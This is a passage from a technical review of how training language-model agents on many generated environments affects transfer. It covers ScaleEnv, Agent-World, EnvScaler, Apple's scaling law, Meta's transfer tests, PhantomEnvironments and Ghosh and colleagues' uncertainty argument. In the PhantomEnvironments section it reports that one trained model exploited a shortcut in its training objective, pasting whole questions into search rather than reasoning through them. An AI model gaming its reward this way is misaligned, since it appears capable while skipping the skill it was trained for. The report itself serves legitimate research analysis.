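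Hu and colleagues also trained one model on a mixture of their three domains, again with about 40,000 examples in total. Compared with the starting model, it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 3.6 in mathematics and 2.2 on knowledge questions. This seems to count against the data-diversity explanation, and it conflicts with the good results Cheng and colleagues got from mixing six subjects. The starting models may explain some of the conflict. Cheng and colleagues began with base models straight from pretraining, while Hu and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and had less left to gain. The mixture also contained only a third as many examples from each domain as the single-domain runs used. Three or six subjects are also far fewer than the thousands of environments that Barnett and colleagues propose.

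## Training language models on hundreds or thousands of environments

Building thousands of environments by hand would be expensive, so in 2026 several groups had language models write them instead. Scores on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with the number of environments, as expected from Barnett and colleagues' argument, but other things often changed at the same time.

### How a program generates environments

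Most of the generated environments are small imitations of the software behind a business or an app. Each has a database, tools that read or change it, tasks, and a checker that determines whether the agent completed a task. A tool is a function the agent calls by writing the function's name and inputs, such as "search_job" with the keyword "nurse".

*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds each environment from only the name of a domain, such as "job seeking". A language model lists the tools the domain needs and the conditions for using them. For instance, an agent must upload a résumé before it can submit an application. Another model determines which database tables the tools need, such as a table of applications for the tool that submits them. Models then write the code and tests for it, and fix whatever fails. A finished domain has about 50 tools and 5 to 20 tables.

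To create a task, a model picks a chain of tools that work in sequence. It fills the database with the records the chain needs, and adds irrelevant ones to make those harder to find. The system runs the chain and saves the final state of the database. A model then writes a request that a user might make, so every request has at least one known solution. The checker compares only the saved database and the one the agent leaves behind, so the agent can use any sequence of steps that produces the right final state. Dates and quantities must match exactly, but the wording of free text can differ.

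*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) started from existing tool-use tasks and had a model infer what kind of environment each one belonged to. Its checker is a list of conditions, and the reward is the share of them that the agent meets. Each environment cost about a dollar, and each task about six cents. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected themes from sources including the specifications of real online services, then used an agent to search the web for data to put in the databases.

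Generated code is often faulty, which can make a task impossible. For example, a task might require the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist. Tu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on tasks from a version of their system that never ran the tools to check that they worked. On τ²-Bench, where an agent helps simulated customers while following a company's written policies, the model's average score rose from 30.1% to only 32.5%. A model trained on properly tested environments scored 38.5%.

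How much the environments differ from each other is also debatable. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classes EnvScaler among systems that add scenarios "within a shared environment paradigm". Under Zhang, Kong and colleagues' definition, two databases with different tools count as different environments because the available actions differ. But in nearly all the environments, the agent calls functions and reads structured text in reply. Training on a thousand of them might prepare a model for a new set of tools but not for a different kind of interface.

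### Agent-World: from ten environments to almost 2,000

Dong and colleagues tested the widest range of training set sizes. They built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools, trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments, and tested them on four parts of three tool-use benchmarks. The average score rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. It rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, then more slowly.

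The main results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show where the improvement occurred:

| Part of benchmark | Untrained | Fully trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (BFCL) | 7.0% | 47.0% | +40.0 |
| Requests over several turns (BFCL) | 35.4% | 44.5% | +9.1 |
| Airline customer service (τ²-Bench) | 26.5% | 40.0% | +13.5 |
| Postgres databases (MCP-Mark) | 4.8% | 19.1% | +14.3 |

The final scores average 37.7%, which doesn't quite match the 38.5% in the scaling experiment. Web search accounts for just over half of the total gain. Most of the models' Postgres scores are multiples of 1/21, so that test probably has 21 tasks, in which case the gain there amounts to three more tasks solved.

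The four parts in the scaling experiment also improved more than most, gaining an average of 19.2 points, compared with 11.9 across all 15 parts of the three benchmarks. The model gained 38.8 points in retail customer service but nothing on MCP-Mark's browser tasks. On one set of BFCL questions that the untrained model already handled well, the score fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

The starting score of 18.4% is for the ordinary Qwen3 model, before any of this training. In Dong and colleagues' standard method, a model first learns to imitate 40,000 rollouts by a stronger ByteDance model, then is trained by reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks. If they also used this method in the scaling experiment, the 20-point rise includes the effect of imitation as well as reinforcement learning.

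Their account of the experiment also leaves out whether the number of tasks stayed fixed as the number of environments grew. If each environment came with its own tasks, the model trained on 1,978 environments had almost 200 times as many tasks as the model trained on 10, and it may have done better simply because it had more practice.

Dong and colleagues also used a diagnostic agent to examine a trained model's failures, then generated new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter model's average on τ²-Bench had risen from 60.2% to 65.4%, and its Postgres score from 29.5% to 38.1%. EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model also improved on τ²-Bench, from 37.9% to 41.6%. The choice of tasks may therefore matter as well as the number of environments, as it did in XLand. But the models also got two extra rounds of training, and the comparison includes no model that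 spent those rounds on ordinary tasks.

### More variety with the same number of tasks

Tu and colleagues trained models on a fixed total of 1,024 tasks drawn from 2, 4, 8 or 16 domains, so the average number of tasks per domain fell from 512 to 64. They used GRPO throughout, with no imitation stage. On both τ²-Bench and VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as food delivery and travel booking, pass@4 rose steadily as the number of domains grew and was still rising at 16.

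This is the best evidence in these studies that a wider range of environments improves reinforcement learning, because neither extra tasks nor imitation can explain the rise. But a set of 16 domains may happen to contain more tasks of a suitable difficulty for GRPO than a set of two.

Variety also seems to have a fairly modest effect compared with training at all. To check that the results didn't depend on a lucky choice of domains, Tu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on two different sets of four. Its average score on VitaBench rose from 9.8% to 13.8% with one set and 13.3% with the other. The main model, trained on 16 domains, averaged 15.0%. Four domains therefore produced roughly 65% to 75% of the main model's gain, although the main model may have trained on a different number of tasks. Tu and colleagues also describe the two sets as non-overlapping but list job seeking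 in both, which weakens the check.

The paper concludes that the diversity of environments matters more than the number of tasks. Its experiment can't show this, because it never varied the number of tasks while keeping the domains the same.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, came closer to that comparison. They began by training a Qwen3 model on either 25,000 or 81,000 real competition programming problems. The extra problems brought little benefit, and performance levelled off early in both runs. They then had a language model generate problems for four environments, all of them about short programs:

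| Environment | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Induction | Write a program from a description and some examples of its inputs and outputs |
| Abduction | Find an input that makes a given program produce a given output |
| Deduction | Predict what a given program will output for a given input |
| Fuzzing | Find a valid input that makes a given test fail |

One model trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. The second model did better on two mathematics benchmarks, although neither had trained on mathematics. On programming, it scored slightly lower with one attempt per problem but solved more problems with ten. Training on the four-environment mixture also gave better mathematics results than training on the 25,000 real problems, both for Qwen3 and for a Llama model of similar size.

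Since the total number of problems was fixed and all the training was reinforcement learning, more practice can't explain the advantage over induction alone. But the four environments train different skills. Deduction, or predicting a program's output, requires step-by-step calculation, which may be better preparation for mathematics than writing programs is. If so, 20,000 deduction problems might have worked as well as the mixture. Sancaktar and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared the mixture only with induction and real programming problems, and they suggest that different environments may help with different skills. Mathematics is also a lenient test of transfer for Qwen models, since Cheng and colleagues found that these models' mathematics scores improved after training on almost any subject.

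### How much comes from imitation

EnvScaler's results show how much of a gain can come from imitation. Song, Chang and colleagues generated 191 environments. They used 140 for imitation, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher, and the other 51 for reinforcement learning. These are the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on three tool-use benchmarks:

| Training | BFCL, several turns | Tau-Bench | ACEBench |
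|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 38.2 | 60.0 |
| Imitation | 37.0 | 41.4 | 71.7 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 41.9 | 44.8 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 37.6 | 42.3 | 63.1 |

(In the original results for reinforcement learning alone, the headings for Tau-Bench and ACEBench appear to be the wrong way round. The table here corrects them by matching the untrained scores.)

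Imitation accounted for about 70% of the average gain from the full training. Reinforcement learning alone produced about half the gain of the full training, so it can improve performance in new environments without demonstrations. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters gained only about 1 point from it. Song, Chang and colleagues think small models explore too poorly to find good strategies and are more easily misled by noisy rewards. If they are right, a model needs a certain amount of ability before it can benefit from varied environments.

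The experiment that varied the number of environments used only imitation, with a 4-billion-parameter model. The largest improvement came between 0 and 20 environments, and scores kept rising after that, but more slowly. The curve looks a lot like Agent-World's, although no reinforcement learning was involved. The environments were selected from a fixed collection of demonstrations, so the models trained on more environments presumably also had more demonstrations to copy.

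Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple separated these two quantities much more thoroughly in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), training 849 models on tasks from up to 64 generated apps. They also relied on imitation, because reinforcement learning for every setting would have taken too much compute.

Szot and colleagues asked whether, for a given number of tasks, it was better to have more apps or more tasks per app. The answer depended on the number of tasks. With between 64 and 512 tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model did best when they all came from 8 apps. With 4,096 or more, it clearly did best with 64 apps. Szot and colleagues suggest that a small number of tasks helps more when the model can practise repeatedly with the same tools. They found a similar reversal with tasks from SimSAT, a different system for generating training data. A developer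 who spreads a small training set over many environments may therefore get a worse result than one who concentrates on a few.

They summarised the results in a formula for a model's expected score:

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

A is the number of apps, and T is the number of tasks per app. S is the number of different starting databases for each task, and D measures how much irrelevant data each database contains. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants estimated separately for each model size. A score of 0 means no improvement over the untrained model, and 1 corresponds to the best scores any of the models reached. The part with A, S and D sets a ceiling on the score, and the part with T describes how close the model gets to it.

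For the 9-billion-parameter model, with one database per task and a moderate amount of irrelevant data, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.67 for 8 apps and 0.80 for 64. More tasks per app can't make up that difference. Szot and colleagues estimated the constants without using the most expensive runs, and the formula predicted the results of those runs with an average error of 0.03. A formula that used only the total number of tasks had an error of 0.17.

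However, the formula uses only the product of A, S and D, so doubling the number of apps raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the amount of irrelevant data. Szot and colleagues chose this form, so it doesn't prove that the two are equally useful, but it fits well without giving new apps extra weight. Adding irrelevant data to existing environments may therefore provide some of the benefit that seems to come from adding new ones.

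They also compared two models of each size that had the same total of 32,768 tasks. One had 32 apps. The other had 64 apps, several starting databases for each task, and more irrelevant data. The results for the 9-billion-parameter model were:

| Test | Untrained | 32 apps | 64 apps, more varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 26.4% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| BFCL, several turns | 39.3% | 47.5% | 49.9% |
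| ASTRA-Bench | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| New apps from the same generator | 1.5% | 56.0% | 63.0% |

On the three independent benchmarks, training with 32 apps raised the average by 12.4 points, and the more varied data added another 2.3. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the more varied data added 1.4 points. Variety helped, but much less than training with 32 apps did. Three aspects of the data changed at once, so these results don't show which of them helped.

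### Coverage of the test or general skill

Even in a well-controlled experiment, test performance could rise with the number of training environments for two reasons. The model may have become better at handling unfamiliar environments in general, or the larger training set may be more likely to include something close to each test task.

It is hard to tell from a benchmark curve whether a model is acquiring a general skill or only learning separate ones. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark requires 100 separate skills, and each training environment teaches one of them, chosen at random. A model that learns only the skills it practises will, on average, have learned a share 1 − 0.99ⁿ of them after n environments. That is about 10% after 10 environments, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500, so another 1,500 would add almost nothing. Agent-World's curve has the same shape, with large gains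 up to 500 environments and small ones afterwards, but a model gradually acquiring a general skill could also produce it.

Agent-World's gains may come from training that covered situations similar to those in the tests. Many of its themes came from services that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to software, and MCP-Mark tests agents on services of this kind. Dong and colleagues attribute the early gains to better "coverage of critical interaction patterns". The model also improved on some less similar tests, but by a smaller amount. On Claw-Eval, a set of realistic assistant tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 25.6% before training to 30.5% after.

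Song, Chang and colleagues tested the coverage explanation directly. They used text embeddings to measure how closely each training environment's topic and tools resembled those in BFCL, then trained one model on the most similar half of the environments and another on the least similar half. Both models did far better on BFCL than the untrained model, and almost as well as each other. This is good evidence that the gains didn't depend on practising with similar topics or tools. However, the experiment trained the models only by imitation. Even the least similar environments also required the model to call functions and keep track of a database over many turns, so the models might have learned little more than how to work in that format.

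Szot and colleagues removed differences in format by connecting every benchmark to the interface they had used in training and keeping the same instructions. In this interface, the agent writes Python code and looks up tools with the same few commands. Their results therefore measure generalisation to new content and new tools, not to new interfaces. The interface resembles that of AppWorld, the independent benchmark on which their models improved most.

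The largest improvement was on new apps from the paper's own generator, from 1.5% to 63.0%, while the score on ASTRA-Bench rose by only 3.7 points. The untrained model was already good at ASTRA-Bench, so it had less room to improve there. But the difference also fits the experiments with games, in which agents did well on new levels from a familiar generator and often much worse on levels that people had designed. The same language model wrote all 64 apps from the same instructions, so they probably share quirks that real software doesn't have.

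A more convincing experiment would train with reinforcement learning on a fixed number of tasks, leave out every environment that resembles the test, and test the agent on a different interface, such as a web browser it controls by clicking. If scores still rose with the number of environments, coverage would be a much less plausible explanation.

### The missing comparison of algorithms

The studies controlled for different things, and none of them compared reinforcement learning algorithms:

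| Study | What increased | Number of tasks fixed? | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Environments, 0 to 1,978 | Not stated with the results | Probably imitation, then GRPO |
| Song, Chang and colleagues | Environments, 0 to 140 | Probably not | Imitation |
| Tu and colleagues | Domains, 2 to 16 | Yes | GRPO |
| Sancaktar and colleagues | Environments, 1 to 4 | Yes | A variant of GRPO |
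| Szot and colleagues | Apps, 8 to 64 | Yes | Imitation |

The two studies that held the number of tasks constant and used only reinforcement learning trained on at most 16 domains and 4 environments, respectively. The data-diversity explanation is about training on hundreds or thousands of environments, and the evidence at that scale comes from Agent-World, the study with the fewest controls.

Agent-World would be a good setting for testing whether the learning algorithm limits generalisation, because adding training environments helped less after the first 500. Researchers could train on the same 1,978 environments with a different algorithm and see whether scores in new environments rise.

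The slowdown alone is not evidence against the algorithm, because the later environments may have been too similar to the earlier ones, or the model may have been too small. Model size probably mattered. On the same four parts of the benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter version improved from an average of 19.4% to 49.3%, a gain of 30 points compared with the smaller model's 19. Some of that difference may come from the extra rounds of targeted training, but a larger model could apparently still learn from the environments.

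## Which features of an environment help transfer

Liu and colleagues at Meta tested whether training in environments that look like real work transfers best, which matters to a developer who can use only a few environments. They trained a language model in one environment at a time and measured its performance in the others.

### Training in one of four environments

The experiments used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a small grid onto a target without getting it stuck. The Sokoban prompts gave the coordinates of every object because the model hardly improved when it was given the grid as a matrix.

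The untrained Llama model did as badly in WebShop as in SciWorld, so it had little ability to lose in either. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting models. They trained one with 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its score there to 34.4% but left it unable to do SciWorld. They trained the other with SFT on the SciWorld demonstrations, mixed with a smaller number of model-generated rollouts from ALFWorld and WebShop.

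They then trained each model with GRPO for 150 steps in a single environment, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The table gives the SFT model's starting scores, then the change in points after training in each environment.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting score) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 | −6.7 |
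| WebShop | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 | −2.2 |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by a little over 4 points on average, which gives a transfer ratio of about −0.12. The model without SFT lost more, an average of 9.5 points, although its Sokoban scores rose slightly. Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. Every starting score is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that Liu and colleagues measured each one on only 128 attempts, and a score from that many attempts has a standard error of 3 or 4 points.

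Training in a realistic environment did not preserve the model's other skills. The model scored 10.0% in SciWorld after training in ALFWorld, lower than after Sokoban (13.0%) or WebShop (13.8%). ALFWorld should have been the best preparation of the three, because its household tasks involve handling objects much as SciWorld's do.

Liu and colleagues ranked the training environments on each held-out test and added up the ranks. For the model with SFT, SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. But the evidence is fairly weak that training on an abstract puzzle (Sokoban) transfers better than training on a realistic household (ALFWorld). Comparing the two directly means excluding both as tests, which leaves only WebShop and SciWorld, where training on Sokoban led by 3.5 and 3.0 points. For the model without SFT, the only shared test was WebShop, and the scores were nearly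 equal, at 15.0% and 15.2%.

Another, simpler explanation for the ranking is that a model loses more elsewhere when it learns more in its training environment. Training in ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest losses, and training in SciWorld produced the smallest. To test this explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the model in Sokoban for 300 steps instead of 150, which raised its gain there to 68.4 points, more than the 60.6 points the ALFWorld model gained in ALFWorld. The Sokoban model still scored well above the ALFWorld model in WebShop, at 36.9% against 30.5%. But it lost its lead in SciWorld, where it scored 9.7% and the ALFWorld model scored 10.0%.

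Liu and colleagues found that training longer in SciWorld doubled the gain there, to 41.8 points, and nearly doubled the average loss elsewhere, from 2.2 to 4.0 points. They conclude that the amount learned doesn't determine how well a model keeps its other skills, but their results support only the weaker claim that it isn't the only factor.

### Richness and planning complexity

Liu and colleagues think two features of an environment explain the ranking. The first is state information richness, which is how much information the agent has to process at each step. The second is planning complexity, which is how hard it is to put together a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

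Richness and planning complexity were both estimated from 128 rollouts per environment, collected from the model with SFT and limited to 50 steps each. The estimate of richness is the average number of characters in an observation, and the estimate of planning complexity is the average rollout length, with every failure counted as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per observation | Average length in steps |
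|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban, the environments where training best preserved other skills, are fairly high on both measures. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, since the agent mostly checks products until one matches. ALFWorld needs more planning, but its observations are short.

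Both measures are crude. In the example Sokoban prompt that Liu and colleagues print, the current list of objects takes up only about 400 of roughly 3,000 characters, and most of the rest is rules and instructions that never change. If the character count covers the whole prompt, as the totals suggest, much of Sokoban's "richness" is text that the agent could safely ignore after the first few attempts.

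The measure of planning has a similar problem. It counts every failure as 50 steps, so an environment where the model usually fails gets a high value even if the solutions are short. Ranking the four environments by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by how often the model failed at the start. If the model's success rates in the 128 rollouts matched its starting scores, its successful attempts took about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 or 14 in ALFWorld. Sokoban may therefore have a high value because the model was bad at it, not because it requires long plans.

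With only four environments, many other pairs of features would fit the ranking equally well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their evidence is only indicative. They also tested only one model family.

They also never varied planning complexity directly, as Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data. They trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 long office tasks, such as reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which to cancel. They mapped one task and found 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changes to real software projects, rose by 5.8 points. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test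 of its code nearly doubled.

This gain fits the idea that practice with long plans carries over to other work. But Ritchie and colleagues didn't train a second model on short office tasks, so general practice with tools could also explain it. They describe the role of long plans as a hypothesis.

### Adding irrelevant text

The richness of an environment's observations is easier to change than the amount of planning its tasks require. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations during training and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. In ALFWorld, they inserted sentences about extra objects, such as a dusty mug. In WebShop, they added advertisements and products that the agent couldn't select, and in Sokoban, they described objects outside the grid, such as a broken crate behind a wall. Adding too little text made no difference, and adding too much made the task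 hard to learn.

They define the improvement as the total change in held-out success divided by total held-out success without the added text:

Δ = Σ(G_added − G_plain) / ΣG_plain,

where G is the success rate in each held-out environment. The table applies this formula to the success rates they report.

| Starting model | Trained in | Held-out average, plain | Held-out average, added text | Gain by the formula | Published gain |
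|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without SFT | ALFWorld | 14.6% | 17.5% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| Without SFT | WebShop | 11.8% | 14.4% | 22.0% | 35.5% |
| Without SFT | Sokoban | 17.8% | 23.0% | 29.6% | 42.5% |
| With SFT | ALFWorld | 16.8% | 17.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| With SFT | WebShop | 13.3% | 17.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| With SFT | Sokoban | 22.3% | 23.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

The published gains for the model with SFT are correct, but those for the model without SFT don't follow from the formula. They roughly match the share of lost success that the added text restored. For example, after ordinary Sokoban training, the model's two held-out scores had fallen by a total of 24.7 points. With the added text, the total was 10.5 points higher, which is 42.5% of the loss.

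The added text helped in all six cases and lowered performance in the training environment only slightly. Of the 15 held-out scores, 11 rose, and most of the total improvement came from four that rose by 7 to 10 points. Only one of the 15 exceeded the starting model's score, so the added text mainly reduced the damage from training and rarely produced positive transfer.

This is good evidence that the added text helps. Liu and colleagues also regard it as causal evidence that richness matters, but the pattern of gains doesn't fit that explanation very well. If ALFWorld transfers poorly because its observations contain too little information, extra text should help most there, but the model with SFT gained 7.0% from it in ALFWorld and 33.4% in WebShop, which already had about twice as much text.

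The randomness of the added text may matter more than its length. Because the sentences kept changing, the model could not rely on the exact wording of an observation, much as added randomness reduced overfitting in CoinRun. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding the same amount of text but keeping it identical in every observation. If length matters more, the fixed text should help about as much as the changing text.

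### Step-by-step reasoning and earlier imitation

Liu and colleagues also changed the method while keeping the environment the same. Their models normally write out reasoning before each action. When the researchers turned this off, performance in the training environment often stayed about the same or improved, but held-out scores usually fell, sometimes drastically. After training in ALFWorld, the model with SFT scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

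The contrast is clearest after training in Sokoban. The model with SFT gained 60.7 points in Sokoban without reasoning and 35.7 with it, but its average in the other three environments was 14.3% without reasoning and 22.3% with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that acts without reasoning learns quick reactions that suit the training environment and fail elsewhere.

This is plausible, but they turned reasoning off in the tests as well as in training, and they give no scores for the starting models without reasoning. Some of the drop may therefore come from having to act without reasoning in an unfamiliar environment, rather than from anything the model learned. A better comparison would train both models as before, then test each with and without reasoning. Contrary to the general pattern, both starting models also did better in Sokoban after WebShop training without reasoning than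 after WebShop training with it.

Earlier SFT had more mixed effects. The next table shows the percentage change in each starting model's held-out scores.

| Trained in | Tested in | In the SFT data? | Model without SFT | Model with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −11% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | −21% | −9% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | −58% | −22% |
| ALFWorld | WebShop | Yes | −56% | −20% |
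| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | +12% | −30% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | +2% | −36% |

(For WebShop after ALFWorld training, Liu and colleagues give lower scores in their analysis of SFT than in their main results. The table uses the main results, and the direction is the same in both.)

SFT made the model much better at keeping its skills in the environments the examples covered. The ALFWorld and WebShop examples were attempts by a model that had not yet been through SFT, and Liu and colleagues kept the failed attempts. Seeing how an environment responds may therefore be enough to protect a skill, even when the examples are poor.

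SFT had the opposite effect in Sokoban, which the examples left out. Using SFT to prepare a model for reinforcement learning might therefore weaken its performance in every environment the examples omit. But Sokoban was the only such environment in the study, and the scores there were low to begin with, so this finding needs testing in more environments.

### Why Qwen models gained a little

Liu and colleagues found losses in almost every held-out test, but Xi and colleagues found small average gains with Qwen models. The choice of environments can't fully explain the difference, because both groups trained a model in ALFWorld and tested it in WebShop. The larger Qwen model gained 5.7 points, while the Llama model lost 7.8 points with SFT and 19.2 without it.

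The starting models probably explain much of it. Xi and colleagues used ordinary Qwen models not specially prepared for these environments, so training in any of them could still teach basic habits, such as giving valid commands. The smaller model's scores also could not fall far, since they started between 13% and 24% in four of the five environments.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, had just raised their model's scores in some of the environments they later tested. Newly learned skills may be easy to lose. The study's two largest losses, both about 19 points, were in WebShop, for the model that had learned to use it in only 20 steps. However, neither group tested this explanation, and the two model families differ in many other ways.

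### Training in an invented world

If realism isn't necessary, an environment might not need any true facts. Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PhantomEnvironments*, where agents answer questions by searching articles about 1,000 fictional people. A program generates the family trees, friendships and articles from fixed rules, without a language model. Questions follow chains of up to seven relationships, such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", and the program works out the correct answers.

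The invented world separates recall from search and reasoning, which ordinary questions mix together. A model may already know the answer to a question about a famous musician from pretraining, but it can answer one about Alice's family only by finding and combining the right articles.

Kabra and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on about 55,000 questions, using each question once. For comparison, they trained the same models on 55,000 questions about the real Wikipedia. They then tested the models on search benchmarks that require several pieces of information. One of these, SynthWorlds, comes in two versions with the same structure, one about real people and things and the other with invented ones in their place. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from one training run, scored from 0 to 100 by how closely the words of each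 answer match the correct one:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained in the invented world | Trained on real Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 44.2 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.1 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 24.5 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 23.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 15.6 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 16.2 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

Training in the invented world greatly improved every score, and facts learned in training can't explain this because none of them were true. The model did as well in a newly generated world of 1,000 people as in the one it had trained on. The search tool and the answer format stayed the same, so the transfer was only to new content. Part of the improvement may come from learning to use that tool and format.

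Training on real data worked better on the three older benchmarks at the top of the table, which draw on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia as the real training questions. Kabra and colleagues report that, for Qwen models, training on the invented world worked better on the three newer benchmarks. In these results, much of that advantage comes from the SynthWorlds version with invented names, which resembles the invented training world; real data was slightly better on the version with real names. FRAMES is the best evidence for training on the invented world because it uses real articles from 2023.

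The difference between the two SynthWorlds scores measures how much a model benefits from facts it already knows. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, this difference was 8.0 points before training, 9.4 after training on real questions and −1.5 after training in the invented world. Only training in the invented world removed this benefit, and it didn't do so in every model family. In the main results, the difference for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini grew from 7.0 to 8.4 points after the same training.

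Because a program writes the questions, Kabra and colleagues could also change their form. Adding questions that compare two people, such as which is older, improved results on comparison questions in the tests. Adding filters, such as "the friend whose hobby is reading", made transfer worse.

The filters had created a shortcut, because a rare hobby or date of birth often identifies the right article. The model could paste the whole question into the search tool and find the answer without working through the chain. It kept doing this in the tests, where the shortcut rarely worked. When asked which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", the model trained with filters searched for the whole question, tried several near-copies of it and gave the wrong song. The model trained on plain chains worked out that the performer was Julian Lennon, searched for the song McCartney had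 written for him and found "Hey Jude".

Kabra and colleagues conclude that the number of links in a chain matters most for transfer. However, all three forms of training used chains of up to seven links, so the experiment doesn't show that long chains are better than short ones. It does show that more detail doesn't necessarily make an environment better. The filters made the questions longer and seemingly harder, but they also let the model avoid using the skill that the questions were meant to teach.

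## Explanations in the objective, the value function and exploration

The model that pasted whole questions into its search tool had learned a policy that its training objective rewarded. Kabra and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the questions. Other researchers have looked for the fault in the learning algorithm. Between 2021 and 2023, those studying games traced poor generalisation to the objective, the value function and weak exploration. Their agents were again small networks that learned from scratch, mostly on 200 levels of each Procgen game.

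### An objective that ignores uncertainty

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising reward on a limited set of tasks can teach the wrong kind of policy, even when the test tasks come from the same source. Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a map that marks their location. With enough practice, the robot reads all its training maps perfectly, so reading the map earns more reward than looking through the windows. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better.

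The map shows everything the robot needs to find the otters, but many ways of reading maps fit the few it has seen, and it can't tell which of them is right for a new zoo. The otters' location is therefore as uncertain to the robot as if the map didn't show it. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. A problem is partially observable when the agent can't see everything that its results depend on, and a good policy for such a problem often has to hedge, or change course after a failure.

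To put this formally, let D be the training tasks and let M be a complete description of how the environment works, including on tasks outside D. Many versions of M fit what the agent saw in D, and P(M | D) is the probability of each. If J_M(π) is the average score of policy π when M is true, the policy's expected score on new tasks is

𝔼[J_M(π)], where M ∼ P(M | D).

This holds if the agent's initial probabilities were reasonable. Ordinary training maximises the score on D alone, where the agent is no longer uncertain because it has practised there.

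The policy that maximises the expected score across versions of an environment may not be the best policy in any one of them. Suppose two versions are equally likely and the agent has three actions. Action A earns 1 point in the first version and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and passing earns nothing. An agent that knew the version would never pass, but one that doesn't know it and can't remember its earlier results should always pass, because A and B each lose half a point on average.

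### Guessing until correct

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument by turning image classification into a reinforcement learning problem. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten labels is right. If it is wrong, it loses one point and guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard method that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. On a new picture, the agent either got the label right immediately or repeated the same wrong guess until the attempt ended.

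A smaller, invented example shows how much this can hurt performance. Suppose an agent accurately estimates that a picture has a 0.6 probability of showing a shirt, 0.3 of showing a coat and 0.1 of showing a dress.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | Fails for ever in 40% of cases |
| Guess at random, each label equally often | 3.0 |
| Guess at random in the best proportions | 2.7 |
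| Rule out each wrong guess and try the next most likely label | 1.5 |

Ruling out wrong guesses takes an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 guesses. With a limit of 20 guesses, always guessing "shirt" would take an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6.

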